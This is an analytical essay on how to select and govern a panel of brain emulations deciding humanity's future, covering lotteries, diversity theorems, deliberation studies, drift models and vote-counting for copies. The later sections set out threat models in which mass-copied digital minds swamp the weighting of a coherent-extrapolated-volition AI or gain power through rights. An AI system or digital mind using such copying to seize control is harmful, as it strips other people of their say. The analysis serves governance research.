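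Excluding people can also insult them. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) defends epistocracy but concedes that it communicates an unflattering comparison between citizens. A lottery avoids this because it doesn't select people by their judgement.

Estlund's argument doesn't fully support a lottery either. He treats equal voting rights as the default because unequal rights add an extra element of rule by some people over others. That addition needs a justification that everyone with a qualified view can accept. A panel drawn by lot would also give 200 people power that nobody else had. Its defenders would still have to justify not letting everyone vote, though they would not have to persuade anyone that the members were wiser.

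### Biases that come with competence

Estlund's demographic objection is that educated people may also have traits that make their judgement worse. If people who sought education were more racist than others even after receiving it, giving them extra votes might lead to worse decisions, even though education had improved their judgement. One remedy is to choose a subset of educated people that matches the population in race, class and sex. Someone could then object that the subset doesn't match the population in religion or sexual orientation, and organisers could balance those too.

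At some point this stops working, because organisers can't reliably test for traits such as hidden racism. Estlund adds that, given the history of privileged groups, it may be reasonable to suspect that some harmful trait remains even if nobody can identify it. This is a demanding standard, and Estlund leaves open whether there might be grounds for dismissing such suspicions. The objection is more persuasive for a panel than for ordinary elections, because people could not correct the panel's permanent decisions if the suspicion turned out to be right.

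Strict selection would magnify even a small bias, as with Machiavellianism among people who approve of uploading. Suppose scores on a competence test had a correlation of 0.2 with how secular people were. If nine in ten people passed, the average person who passed would be more secular than 52 per cent of humanity. The average person among the world's 200 highest scorers would be more secular than about 87 per cent, although this assumes that both traits follow a bell curve even that far from the average.

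Some advocates of emulation would choose the first people to be scanned on the basis of their philosophical competence. Early emulations might control vast resources, and any serious mistake in their values could become permanent. Careful philosophers might be less likely to make such a mistake.

Critics accept that this would reduce the danger but expect many people to object that the philosophers' values are unrepresentative. Atheism is much more common among philosophers than in the world's population. If careful thought leads people to atheism because there is no god, a panel with many atheists may be better informed. But if philosophy mostly attracts people who are already atheists, the test would reward something other than good judgement. Believers have little reason to accept the first explanation, and organisers have no neutral way to show that it is true.

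Another worry is that power would corrupt the philosophers. They might become more selfish, or conclude that they ought to put their own interests first. Once in control, they might also refuse to scan anyone else. One answer is to scan enough people for the decent ones to restrain the others, and to regulate emulations from the start. These measures might restrain a few dangerous members on a panel of 200, but they would not help against a bias that nearly all the members shared.

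Some people who favour choosing philosophers also deny that there are correct values. If there are none, philosophers can't know them better than anyone else. Philosophers may be better at working out what they themselves would want after reflection, but that gives them no authority over people who want something different. A more cautious proposal is to wait until people understand what makes philosophical reasoning reliable. That understanding would also help organisers decide what to test for.

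### Whether diversity can beat ability

Defenders of a lottery can't rely on fairness alone. Estlund points out that tossing a coin between two policies would also be fair, because everyone would have an equal (zero) chance of affecting the result. If a coin toss is a bad way to decide humanity's future, defenders of a lottery need some reason to expect 200 randomly chosen people to do better.

Lu Hong and Scott Page offered a possible reason to choose by lottery in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They found that a randomly selected team could do better than a team of the best individual performers. In a large population, the best performers tend to approach a problem in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same places.

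*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example of how this can happen. A problem has four possible answers, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each solver starts from an answer and either replaces it with a better one or keeps it.

| Starting answer | First solver's answer | Second solver's answer | Third solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.25) | B | A | B |
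| B (0.5) | B | C | B |
| C (0.75) | D | C | C |
| D (1) | D | D | D |

The first solver reaches an average value of 0.75 over the four starting points, and each of the others averages about 0.69. But a team made up only of copies of the first solver gets stuck at B if it starts from A. If the first and second solvers take turns, they can go from A to B, then to C and D. Diversity helps only if someone can make progress where the others are stuck. The third solver also differs from the first, but pairing them doesn't help because neither can get past B.

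The theorem assumes that all solvers agree on the value of every answer and that exactly one answer is best. It also assumes that no solver ever makes an answer worse or can always find the best one alone. Whenever the current answer is not the best, at least one solver in the population must be able to improve on it. One solver must also be better on average than each of the others, and there must be an unlimited supply of identical copies of every solver.

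The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argues that these assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. She illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Throwing the die 50 times selects a group that almost certainly includes all six. A second group, the best 50 from another 10,000 throws, is almost certainly 50 copies of the best solver. The first group does better because it includes the best solver and the other five. The theorem doesn't show that a random sample of 200 from billions would have the same advantage, since it would leave out nearly everyone.

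Thompson also objects that employers can't clone job applicants. That objection has less force for emulations, because organisers could copy them. The theorem might therefore be a reason not to fill a panel with copies of one exceptionally wise person, at least until the copies have diverged.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers looked for high values on a ring of 2,000 random numbers. Each solver could make jumps of three different lengths. In one version, ten random solvers scored 94.53 together, compared with 92.56 for the ten best. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) found that the random team had all 12 possible jumps in nearly half of the cases, so it could try them all. The random numbers also had no pattern that an expert could exploit.

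When Reijula and Kuorikoski added such a pattern, the most able solvers won in small groups and on simpler problems. Random groups did slightly better when both the group and the problem were larger. Thompson repeated the original kind of simulation and found that the most diverse teams possible did worse than a typical random team. In her view, the random teams had won because of randomness, which often improves computer searches.

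The model assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as an improvement, and Romaniega notes that political philosophers don't usually share this assumption. The model therefore may not apply to a panel of 200 with a very complex problem, even though such a panel might seem to be in the region where random groups do better. If one member thinks a larger population would be better and another thinks it would be worse, each will regard the other's improvement as a mistake, and the theorem can't be used to decide which of them is right.

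Hélène Landemore uses Hong and Page's theorem to argue that large, inclusive groups make better decisions than small groups of experts. Romaniega objects that she leaves out conditions the theorem needs, and argues that her own result, properly applied, would support a form of epistocracy. He still considers diversity important, and the case for including varied people doesn't depend on this theorem. Varied people can raise questions that a more skilled philosopher might never think to ask, such as why someone in New Guinea would refuse a generous offer.

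Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that diversity matters more when groups estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. For decisions and creative problems, it is often unclear which matters more. The panel would face all of these tasks, so it would probably need both diversity and ability.

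### Protection against capture

Alexander Guerrero favours lotteries because he thinks powerful interests can easily capture elected politicians, who need support to win office and whose voters know too little to hold them to account. With a lottery, nobody can groom or buy a lawmaker before the draw. Suppose a company trained 10,000 sympathisers before organisers drew 200 people at random from the whole world. About one panel in 4,000 would include a sympathiser, if everyone drawn agreed to serve. Guerrero's argument doesn't depend on random groups being wiser.

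If organisers selected the highest scorers on a published test, the company would need to coach only 101 successful candidates to control a majority. It could also try to influence the people who wrote or marked the test. Keeping the test secret would make coaching harder, but outsiders would then struggle to tell whether the marking was honest.

The members could still be captured after a lottery, because there would be only 200 of them to influence and whoever controlled their hardware could pressure them throughout. A lottery removes one opportunity for corruption, but organisers would also need independent control of the hardware and a way to detect interference with the members.

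### Combining the two methods

Organisers could hold the lottery among everyone who passed a modest test. Rawls's criteria suggest a low threshold, such as the ability to follow an argument and a willingness to consider other people's interests. This would answer Brennan's objection to incompetent decision-makers and produce far less bias than a search for the wisest people. But even a test that nine in ten people passed would exclude about 800 million people, some of whom could reasonably object that it measured their schooling or command of the language. It would be fairer to teach people first and exclude only those who still could not take part after months or years of subjective time.

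A second option is to choose a panel at random and give it expert advisers, also emulated, who cannot vote. This would largely meet Estlund's objection, since members could accept or reject the advice for their own reasons. It would also provide knowledge that a small random group might lack. But experts can narrow a debate, as the Global Assembly's evaluators suspected. To reduce this risk, members could choose their own advisers and hear from rival schools of thought, including religious ones.

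Two chambers would give the wise more power. A chamber of people chosen for their judgement could write proposals, and a random chamber could approve or reject them. The first chamber could keep out proposals it found badly reasoned, but it couldn't pass anything alone. If each chamber independently approved 20 per cent of bad proposals and 80 per cent of good ones, together they would approve 4 per cent of the bad proposals and 64 per cent of the good ones. They would stop fewer bad proposals if both chambers heard the same evidence or had the same prejudices.

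Someone would still have to choose the expert chamber. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy can itself produce a kind of epistocracy that avoids the objections about disagreement and demographics. Voters could similarly elect the expert chamber, judging candidates by their own ideas of good judgement rather than by an official test. But elections would bring back the risk of capture that worries Guerrero.

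For irreversible decisions, two chambers would probably be worth the extra difficulty. They would reject some good plans, but people could usually revise those and try again, whereas they could not undo an approved bad plan. For other decisions, a random panel with advisers would be simpler, and nobody would have to accept an official ranking of who was wise.

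## Whether the group still represents anyone after centuries of deliberation

Even the most carefully chosen panel will match humanity only on the day its members are scanned. Members deliberate to improve their opinions, so if deliberation works, they will come to believe things that people outside the panel don't. Lafont raises the same objection to mini-publics, which deliberate for a few days rather than a millennium.

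### The public as it would think

The political scientist James Fishkin, in *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, argues that a deliberating group represents what the public would think if everyone had deliberated in the same way under good conditions. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* quotes his 1991 description of a deliberative poll, which "models what the public would think if it had a more adequate chance" to judge the issues. On this account, members who change their minds are evidence of how other people would change theirs.

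Fishkin sets conditions for making this claim. Before deliberation starts, the group must match the public in attitudes as well as demographics, and it must be large enough for organisers to tell a real change of opinion from chance. Members need balanced evidence, time for discussion and answers to their questions. They record their opinions in questionnaires before and after deliberating, and keeping these confidential reduces the pressure to agree. A control group answers the same questions without deliberating, so that organisers can tell whether the discussion or outside events changed opinions.

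The panel could meet the conditions that apply at the start, but an ordinary control group would help little, because its members would live through only one year. To separate the effects of argument from those of a very long life as software, organisers would need a second set of emulations who lived just as long without discussing humanity's values.

Fishkin doesn't want members of a deliberative group to become experts, because he thinks the public's advice has a different kind of value from an expert's. He also wants them to weigh values in a practical choice, since general discussions of liberty or equality soon turn into slogans. Panel members would be experts within a few decades, and much of their agenda would be abstract.

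The condition in the counterfactual would also change, from a weekend of discussion to 1,000 years as a program with 199 others. Many people would accept that their opinion after a well-run weekend was still their own, but they might not say the same of the opinion they would hold after 1,000 years.

### What a weekend of discussion does

Most evidence on how far deliberation changes people's views comes from events lasting a few days. One was America in One Room, held in Dallas in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that 523 registered voters completed the long weekend. The research organisation NORC recruited them by stratified random sampling, along with a control group of 844. Participants discussed five policy areas in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed with one another.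 They rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the event.

On 26 of the proposals, Republicans and Democrats began far apart, with at least 15 per cent of each party at opposite ends of the scale. They finished closer together on 22 of these. Republican support for taking in fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, and Democratic support for a government savings bond for every newborn child fell from 62 to 21 per cent. The control group hardly changed. Earlier deliberative polls had found little or no change among people who received information without discussing it. What a person would think on reflection therefore seems to depend partly on whom they talk to.

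Deliberation can also change how people feel about their political system. In a later America in One Room poll, on democratic reform, the share of participants who were dissatisfied fell by 18 points to 54 per cent, according to Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*. Members of an emulated panel might similarly become much happier with government by panel than people outside the panel are.

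The researchers questioned the Dallas participants again ten months later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Policy area | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
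| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |

Opinions on immigration, the economy and foreign policy had mostly returned to where they began. Once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group, the lasting effects on policy opinions seemed to disappear, although participants still voted differently from the control group a year later. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for public consultation, which is meant to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh. Afterwards people forget, and go back to their usual friends and news sources.

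That is a good defence of advice on next year's laws. It is weaker for a permanent decision, because it implies that the same people, back in ordinary life, would soon stop holding the opinions behind the decision. Panel members would never go back to ordinary life, so nothing would pull their views towards the public's. They would live through the equivalent of about 90,000 such weekends in a row, and nobody can work out from one weekend what they would believe by the end.

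### When like-minded people deliberate

Discussion can also drive people further apart. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment with 63 people in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs separately discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The main effect was that liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives became more conservative.

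The two experiments don't contradict each other. Fishkin and colleagues explain that Sunstein attributes this kind of polarisation to members of a like-minded group hearing more arguments on one side and comparing themselves with the people around them. Organisers in Dallas countered the first cause with balanced briefings and mixed groups, and the second with confidential questionnaires. But the results show that what people would think if they deliberated depends on who they deliberate with and under what rules. Fishkin can reply that only mixed groups with balanced information count as good conditions, and most people would probably agree with him about deliberation that lasts a weekend.

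A panel that met those conditions at first might later stop meeting them. Once members had settled some of their disagreements, they would hear fewer arguments for the losing side. Outsiders could not keep supplying balanced briefings to people who thought 1,000 times faster, unless the panel paused. Secret ballots would conceal less among 200 people who had known one another for centuries. A group that began like the one in Dallas could slowly come to resemble those in Boulder or Colorado Springs.

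### Whether a second panel would agree

If there is one counterfactual public, panels drawn separately and run the same way should reach much the same conclusions. There is little evidence on this. *Experts and evidence* (Roberts et al., 2020) examines three citizens' juries that considered onshore wind farms in different parts of Scotland. Repeating a question like this is useful, but local circumstances could explain any disagreement between juries in different places. Comparing juries run by different organisers is harder still, because published accounts often leave out how the organisers recruited and informed the jurors.

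Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, tested whether one jury would judge similar cases in the same way. Members discussed cases online under pseudonyms, which the researchers changed between cases so that nobody realised they had worked together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, although earlier research had suggested that a few early remarks could lead the same group to different verdicts. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports 1,403 participants and 259 trials in what appears to be the same experiment.

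This suggests that short discussions are less erratic than one might fear. However, the jurors brought the same opinions to both cases, whereas two separately drawn panels would start with different ones. The discussions were also far too short for small early differences to build up.

Emulation would allow a much stricter test. Organisers could run the same 200 people twice from their original scans, presenting the evidence in a different order each time. If the two runs reached different conclusions, there would be no single answer to what even these 200 people would think after long reflection, and so no such answer for the panel to report about everyone else.

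### Drift by chance

A simple model shows how a panel could move far from the public's views without anyone finding a better argument. Suppose that in each round, every member replaces their view on some question with that of a member chosen at random, possibly themselves. Biologists use the same model to study how genes spread through a population by chance.

Diversity here means the chance that two different members disagree. After a round, there is a 1 in 200 chance that any two members copied the same person, in which case they agree. Otherwise they copied two different people, who disagreed as often as any other pair. Expected diversity therefore falls by 1/200 each round:

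expected diversity after t rounds = starting diversity × (1 − 1/200)ᵗ

About 61 per cent of it is left after 100 rounds and under 1 per cent after 1,000. Nobody knows how long a round would last in a real panel. The calendar year would fit 1,000 rounds if members' opinions turned over once every subjective year, but only 100 if they turned over once every subjective decade.

Suppose that 30 per cent of members hold a certain view at the start. Each member has a 30 per cent chance of copying someone who holds it, so on average its share stays the same. But in any one group the share changes at random, typically by about three percentage points in the first round and ten over the first ten rounds. It stops changing only when everybody holds the view or nobody does, which takes about 240 rounds on average. Because the average share stays at 30 per cent, the view has a 30 per cent chance of becoming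 universal.

This process is fair as a lottery. Each member's original view has the same 1 in 200 chance of becoming the view of the whole panel, so a view's chance of winning equals the share of members who held it at the start. If the panel began as a fair sample, the views of each group outside it had a chance in proportion to the group's size.

Drift is a poor way to reach a compromise, though. Suppose 30 per cent of members want to spend a resource on one purpose and 70 per cent on another. They could split it 30 to 70, but drift would give everything to one side, and three times in ten that would be the smaller side. Each side receives the same amount on average either way, but an irreversible decision happens only once, so the losers could not win anything back later. They might also never learn that they had lost by luck, because once all the members agreed, they would probably believe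 that arguments had persuaded them.

If members moved halfway toward one another's views instead of copying them, the panel would also end up unanimous, but close to its starting average. That would be much better for questions about amounts, though it wouldn't help with questions that have no middle answer, such as whether scripture is true.

New ideas would not prevent the drift either. Suppose each member has a 1 per cent chance per round of inventing a completely new view. Two members would then disagree about 80 per cent of the time, indefinitely, so the panel would look healthy. But after 1,000 rounds, almost certainly no member would hold any of the views originally brought from outside.

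A larger panel drifts more slowly. With one round a year, 200 members would lose more than 99 per cent of their diversity in 1,000 subjective years. The same hardware could instead run 3,000 members for about 67 subjective years, and they would lose about 2 per cent.

### When arguments move people

Real people don't copy opinions at random, and even a slight preference for one view greatly raises its chance of becoming universal. Suppose members are 1 per cent more likely to copy someone who holds the 30 per cent view than someone who doesn't. By a standard approximation from population genetics, the view's chance rises from 30 to about 71 per cent, and a 2 per cent advantage raises it to about 91 per cent. Separate panels would then usually reach the same conclusion, as Fishkin's answer requires.

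Good arguments could still get lost. A view that only one member holds at first has a 0.5 per cent chance of spreading to the whole group by chance, and a 1 per cent advantage raises this only to about 2 per cent. Members could improve the odds by keeping written records and returning to old arguments, as scholars do.

The model gives the same result whatever the reason people prefer a view. A view might spread because the reasons for it are good, or because it is flattering to emulations, suits the way human brains happen to work or has an unusually eloquent advocate. A 1 per cent bias would barely be noticeable over a weekend, but over centuries it could decide the outcome. Comparing separate panels would not reveal such a bias if they all shared it.

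Stubbornness spreads a view even better than a slight advantage does. If one member never changes their mind and everyone else copies at random, on average half the others will hold that member's view after about 138 rounds, and all but one or two will after 1,000. Real people would notice a colleague who never listened, and many would stop listening in return. Still, organisers who choose members for open-mindedness should worry about the few they misjudge.

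Running several panels that never met would at least help to distinguish luck from argument. If luck alone decided a question on which 30 per cent began on one side, two panels would agree 58 per cent of the time, and ten panels would all agree less than 3 per cent of the time. Agreement among all ten would therefore be strong evidence that something other than luck had influenced them. The test reveals much less about a view that starts with very few supporters, because luck would usually eliminate it from every panel.

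### Members who leave

Representation also suffers if some kinds of people leave more often than others. Citizens' assemblies lose members between the lottery and the first day. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) studied records from 22 Canadian and three American assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, and people with little education or insecure housing dropped out more often. The researchers suspect that illness, childcare and work keep people away, and that people with less money find these problems harder to overcome.

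Emulations might ask the organisers to switch them off because they missed their families, found the work pointless or could not bear where the argument was going. These reasons are much closer to a person's values than practical problems such as missing a bus. Suppose half the panel has strong ties to a family or religious community outside, and three in every 1,000 of them leave each subjective year, compared with one in 1,000 of the others. After 1,000 years, about 5 per cent of the first group and 37 per cent of the second would remain. The first group's share of the panel would have fallen from 50 to 12 per cent, although the difference in any single year would have been barely noticeable.

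Assemblies choose alternates to replace members who leave. Assos and colleagues' method uses data from past assemblies to estimate how likely each member is to leave, simulates many possible sets of departures, and picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. An assembly has to choose its alternates before it knows who will leave. The organisers of an emulated panel would have an easier task, because they could pause the panel, see who had left and then look for a replacement. But even a replacement who restored the quotas by matching the departed member's age, sex and religion would lack that member's experience of centuries of argument.

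The method also assumes that members leave independently, which is reasonable for strangers. After centuries together, friends might leave as a group, or a whole faction might walk out. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, allow for this by treating selection as a game against an opponent who picks the most damaging pattern of departures consistent with rough estimates. On data from real assemblies, preparing for an opponent that was too strong tended to do more harm than preparing for one that was too weak. Organisers would therefore do better not to plan for unlikely mass walkouts.

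### Whether newcomers could catch up

Organisers could replace members on a schedule instead of waiting for them to leave. Kalaycı and Micha cite the German-speaking community of Belgium, which has had a standing citizens' council with rotating panels since 2019. Members of permanent assemblies typically serve for six months or a year.

Rotation is the most effective remedy for drift in the copying model. If organisers replaced one randomly chosen member per round with someone drawn from the public, the panel would keep about two-thirds of the public's diversity for as long as it ran. Each view's share of the panel would still fluctuate, but newcomers would keep moving it back towards that view's share of the public. With one round per subjective year, this would take 1,000 extra scans. Only a year would have passed for the public by the end, so even the last recruit would have roughly the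 same outlook as the first members had at the start.

Choosing the newcomers well is difficult. Kalaycı and Micha looked for sequences of panels in which each panel represents the population, and so does the combined membership of all panels so far. Their guarantee limits how much further a large group can be from its nearest representative than from the best one available. When both requirements must be met, the limit grows about fourfold with each new panel, so after ten panels it is too loose to be useful. If only the combined membership must be representative, the limit stays constant however many panels there are. Real sequences may do better than either guarantee.

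Newcomers would also have to understand the debate. If each member added a page a day to the record, it would reach about 36 million pages after 500 subjective years. Someone who read 100 pages a day for ten years would read 1 per cent of it. The language might also be an obstacle, since few English speakers today can read the English of 1,000 years ago without training.

This problem may be manageable. Physics students learn from textbooks in a few years what took centuries to discover, and a newcomer to the panel could study for 20 subjective years in about a week of calendar time. But physics students can check what they learn by repeating the experiments, which newcomers to a moral debate could not do. The winners of past arguments would write the textbook, and newcomers might learn their conclusions as though they were facts. To reduce this risk, organisers could let each group of newcomers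 discuss the main questions among themselves and record their opinions before reading anything the panel had written. Members who had lost past debates could also write their own textbook.

Newcomers who had prepared in this way could also check the panel's work. If new random samples of people studied the arguments on both sides and repeatedly came to agree with the panel, that would be some evidence that the rest of the public would too. If the conclusions convinced only people who had spent 300 years on the panel, the panel could hardly claim to know what ordinary people would think under good conditions.

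### Corruption or learning

Suppose the panel announces that humanity should give up biological life, and nearly everyone outside is horrified. People who trusted the panel because its members were like them will probably think the members have been corrupted. The members have spent almost their whole lives without bodies, children or neighbours, and have come to prefer the life they know. Restoring them to their state on the day of the scan would undo the corruption, but it would also erase everything they had learned.

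Past changes in moral opinion are a flawed reason to trust the members' judgement. If 200 Europeans from the year 1000 had gone on arguing until today, they might now reject slavery and judicial torture, which would have baffled or appalled their contemporaries. Most people now would say that the 200 had learned something, but they would be judging by the standards that these changes in opinion produced. Had history gone differently, people might be just as pleased with worse values. Moral opinion also changed partly because of wars, trade and revolts by the people who were suffering, which a panel would know only from reports.

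A third view is that nobody outside the group could tell whether its members had become wiser or been corrupted. Either way, they would be confident, have answers to every objection and regard the public as ignorant. Outsiders who read the arguments might be persuaded only by the members' skill at arguing, and those who weren't persuaded might have failed to understand.

Some kinds of drift would leave traces. Drift caused by luck would lead separate panels to different conclusions. Self-interest would tend to produce conclusions that gave emulations more hardware, power or longer lives, and people could demand stronger evidence for those. A bias that every human mind shares would be much harder to find, but people outside the group would share it too, and might have been misled by it themselves.

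The checks would work best on a short deliberation. After 20 subjective years, members would still remember ordinary life well, newcomers could read a fair part of the record, and the deliberation would have taken about a week of real time. Organisers could then publish the results, let the public argue about them for a year, and start again with a new panel. Fifty 20-year panels would have as much total thinking time as one 1,000-year panel. They would probably make less progress on the hardest problems, but it would be much easier to show that they were still thinking on the public's behalf.

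## Copies, votes and the dominance of a few originals

So far, each panel member has been a single program with one vote. But members could copy themselves, and organisers would have a financial reason to copy them too. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that scanning one brain and copying the emulation would take fewer resources than scanning many brains. A 200-seat panel could then contain far fewer than 200 different people, and whoever had the most copies would have the most votes.

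### Why one mind, one vote fails

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what happens if digital minds have the same political rights as humans. Software can multiply as fast as people can build hardware to run it, so digital minds could soon form an enormous majority and control welfare payments and property law. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, humans would change their constitutions to stop elections going to whoever could afford "the largest number of voting-clones".

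A thought experiment shows how little storage such an attack could need. Designers plan for a powerful AI to carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI will give every human equal weight, including emulations. A week before it starts, a villain emulates himself and makes a trillion copies, giving each one a unique experience so that it arguably counts as a separate person. He has storage for only a few hundred separate emulations, but the copies are so similar that he can fit them all in a compressed archive. The other 8.2 billion people now have less than 1 per cent of the total weight.

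The reply that the copies would fight one another holds only if each copy's aims refer to itself, as when each wants to rule. If the villain wanted everyone to follow his religion, all the copies would want the same thing and could work together. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) similarly argue that copying an AI system whose goals don't refer to itself produces a population with identical motives.

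Another reply is to accept the result, because what a trillion conscious beings want matters. That may be a reason to treat the copies well once they exist, but a society can owe them decent lives without having to let the man who made them decide everyone's future.

Designers of online voting already deal with Sybil attacks, in which one person votes under many false identities. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) proposes admitting only real, natural persons, with one vote each. Checking that a voter has a real mind would not be enough for emulations, because every copy might have one. Officials would also have to find out which original each emulation came from.

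Using that information to limit a copy's vote may look like discrimination. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence, but they don't think equal status always requires equal treatment. They imagine people who can turn garden waste into babies every few minutes, and expect that any society with a welfare system would restrict births. If a restriction would be acceptable for those people, it may also be acceptable for digital minds. In their later paper, they add that illegal copies might be given less political power than similar minds, to discourage people from making them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also supports some rights for digital people, but warns that other rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

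### A few hundred originals

Copies of a few people could dominate without anyone rigging a vote. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most emulations would descend from the few hundred humans who were most productive in an economy of emulations. An employer who needs 1,000 programmers could hire one outstanding programmer and copy her 1,000 times. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson said that even if ten billion people were available for scanning, there would be demand for only the few best.

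Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson expects at most about 1,000 originals, with perhaps billions or even trillions of copies each. A billion copies of each of 1,000 originals would make a trillion emulations. If every mind had a vote, biological humans would have less than 1 per cent of the votes, as in the story of the villain.

Hanson thinks a few hundred originals would supply all the variety in values that an economy of emulations needs. A panel meant to represent humanity needs a different kind of variety. Employers would have no reason to copy a subsistence farmer or a contemplative monk, even if many people shared their outlook.

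In his Econlib review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In a later Econlib post (2016), he suggests that employers could make a few dozen copies of a worker, threaten them to find out how much they could do, and then demand the same from every other copy. He argues in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves would be more profitable because their owners would not have to spend money frightening them.

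Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain help only with routine physical work. He thinks the best comparison is with the few hundred most productive people today, and that torture could not make them more productive. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect their emulations to be treated decently or die against their will.

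Hanson is probably right about creative work, at least if employers can't easily find people who are both brilliant and submissive. But an owner who wanted votes could copy the most obedient original available, because the copies wouldn't need to be good at anything else. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the making of such minds.

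### What a bloc of copies is worth

Suppose a panel has 200 votes, and 20 of them belong to one lineage whose copies always agree. The other 180 members vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, and a coin toss settles ties. The lineage would win about 93 per cent of these contests, whereas a single member on a panel of 200 independent voters would win about 53 per cent. A good approximation is:

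chance of winning ≈ Φ(k ÷ √n)

k is the number of copies, n is the number of other voters, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above the average. For the lineage of 20, k ÷ √n is 20 ÷ 13.4, or about 1.5.

The British scientist Lionel Penrose pointed out in 1946 that a determined group could sway a large electorate if it was about as big as the square root of the number of undecided voters. A bloc of that size wins 84 per cent of even contests. Among 8.2 billion independent voters, the bloc would need only about 90,000 copies. Real elections are seldom so even, and voters influence one another, so an attacker would usually need many more.

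In the 1960s the American lawyer John Banzhaf measured a voter's power in a similar way, by how often switching their vote would change the result. In an even contest, a voter always wins when their vote is decisive and wins half the time when it isn't, so their power equals twice their chance of winning, minus one.

| Copies that always agree | Share of the 200 votes | Even contests won | Contests the bloc decides |
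|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 53% | 6% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 64% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 77% | 53% |
| 20 | 10% | 93% | 86% |
| 40 | 20% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The bloc also reduces every other member's power. With 20 identical copies on the panel, the chance that any other member's vote decides a contest falls from nearly 6 per cent to about 2 per cent. The lineage has 44 times as much power as any of these members, with only 20 times as many votes.

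Copies help a lineage even when the other panel members lean against it. If each of the others has a 55 per cent chance of voting against the lineage, it would win about 9 per cent of the time with a single member and about 56 per cent of the time with a bloc of 20.

### Five ways to count copies

A simple remedy is to give each lineage one vote. *3. Uploading*, a post from a series on AI and ethics, suggests counting the original biological person, so that all their emulations share one vote. *Book Review*, a discussion of *The Age of Em* on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes Hanson's similar idea that "copy clans" are a natural unit for political representation. Someone who made 10,000 copies would then gain no votes. But the lineage would need a way to decide its vote when the copies disagreed. If the majority decided, and 5,100 copies supported a proposal while 4,900 opposed it, the opponents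 could make another 300 copies of themselves and win. Copying would still be a way to gain votes within the lineage.

Dividing the vote prevents this. When a member makes a copy, the two share the member's existing vote, so a faction gains no votes by copying its members. A participant in *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion about democracy among emulations, notes that total voting power stays the same and the balance of opinion shifts only when somebody changes their mind. Copies made without the member's agreement are harder to handle. If a thief made 99 copies of a dissenting member, the member would be left with a hundredth of a vote. The rule would therefore have to apply only to copies the member had agreed to, but whoever owned the hardware might pressure the member into agreeing.

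Organisers could instead give each person one vote at birth, which only one being could hold at a time. That keeps the count simple, but two copies would both remember having had the vote before they separated. If they tossed a coin for it, the loser might live for 900 subjective years without a vote. The rule also doesn't cover minds that were never born. Another participant in *Ideas wanted* proposes building such a mind as a representative, using memories contributed by everyone. It would have millions of originals, and duplicates would be merged so that people with many copies gain nothing.

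A fourth possibility is to give copies more weight as they become more different. Organisers could reuse the earlier formula for effective sample size, which gives people less weight when their views are more closely correlated. Twenty copies would share one vote if they always agreed, 1.9 votes if the correlation was 0.5, and 6.9 if it was 0.1. But a lineage could make its copies differ in trivial ways, such as their favourite colours, while keeping their political aims the same. Organisers could measure only differences on important questions, but that would reward disagreement. If they applied the rule to unrelated members too, a hundred people who had independently reached the same conclusion would lose most of their votes, while a few people with unusual views would keep theirs.

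A ban on copying would avoid all these calculations. It would be fairly easy to enforce on a panel whose hardware was in one building, but much harder in a whole society. Bostrom and Shulman think a society with digital minds would need to monitor even privately owned computers. They suggest sending in a digital inspector that reports any crime and forgets everything else it saw.

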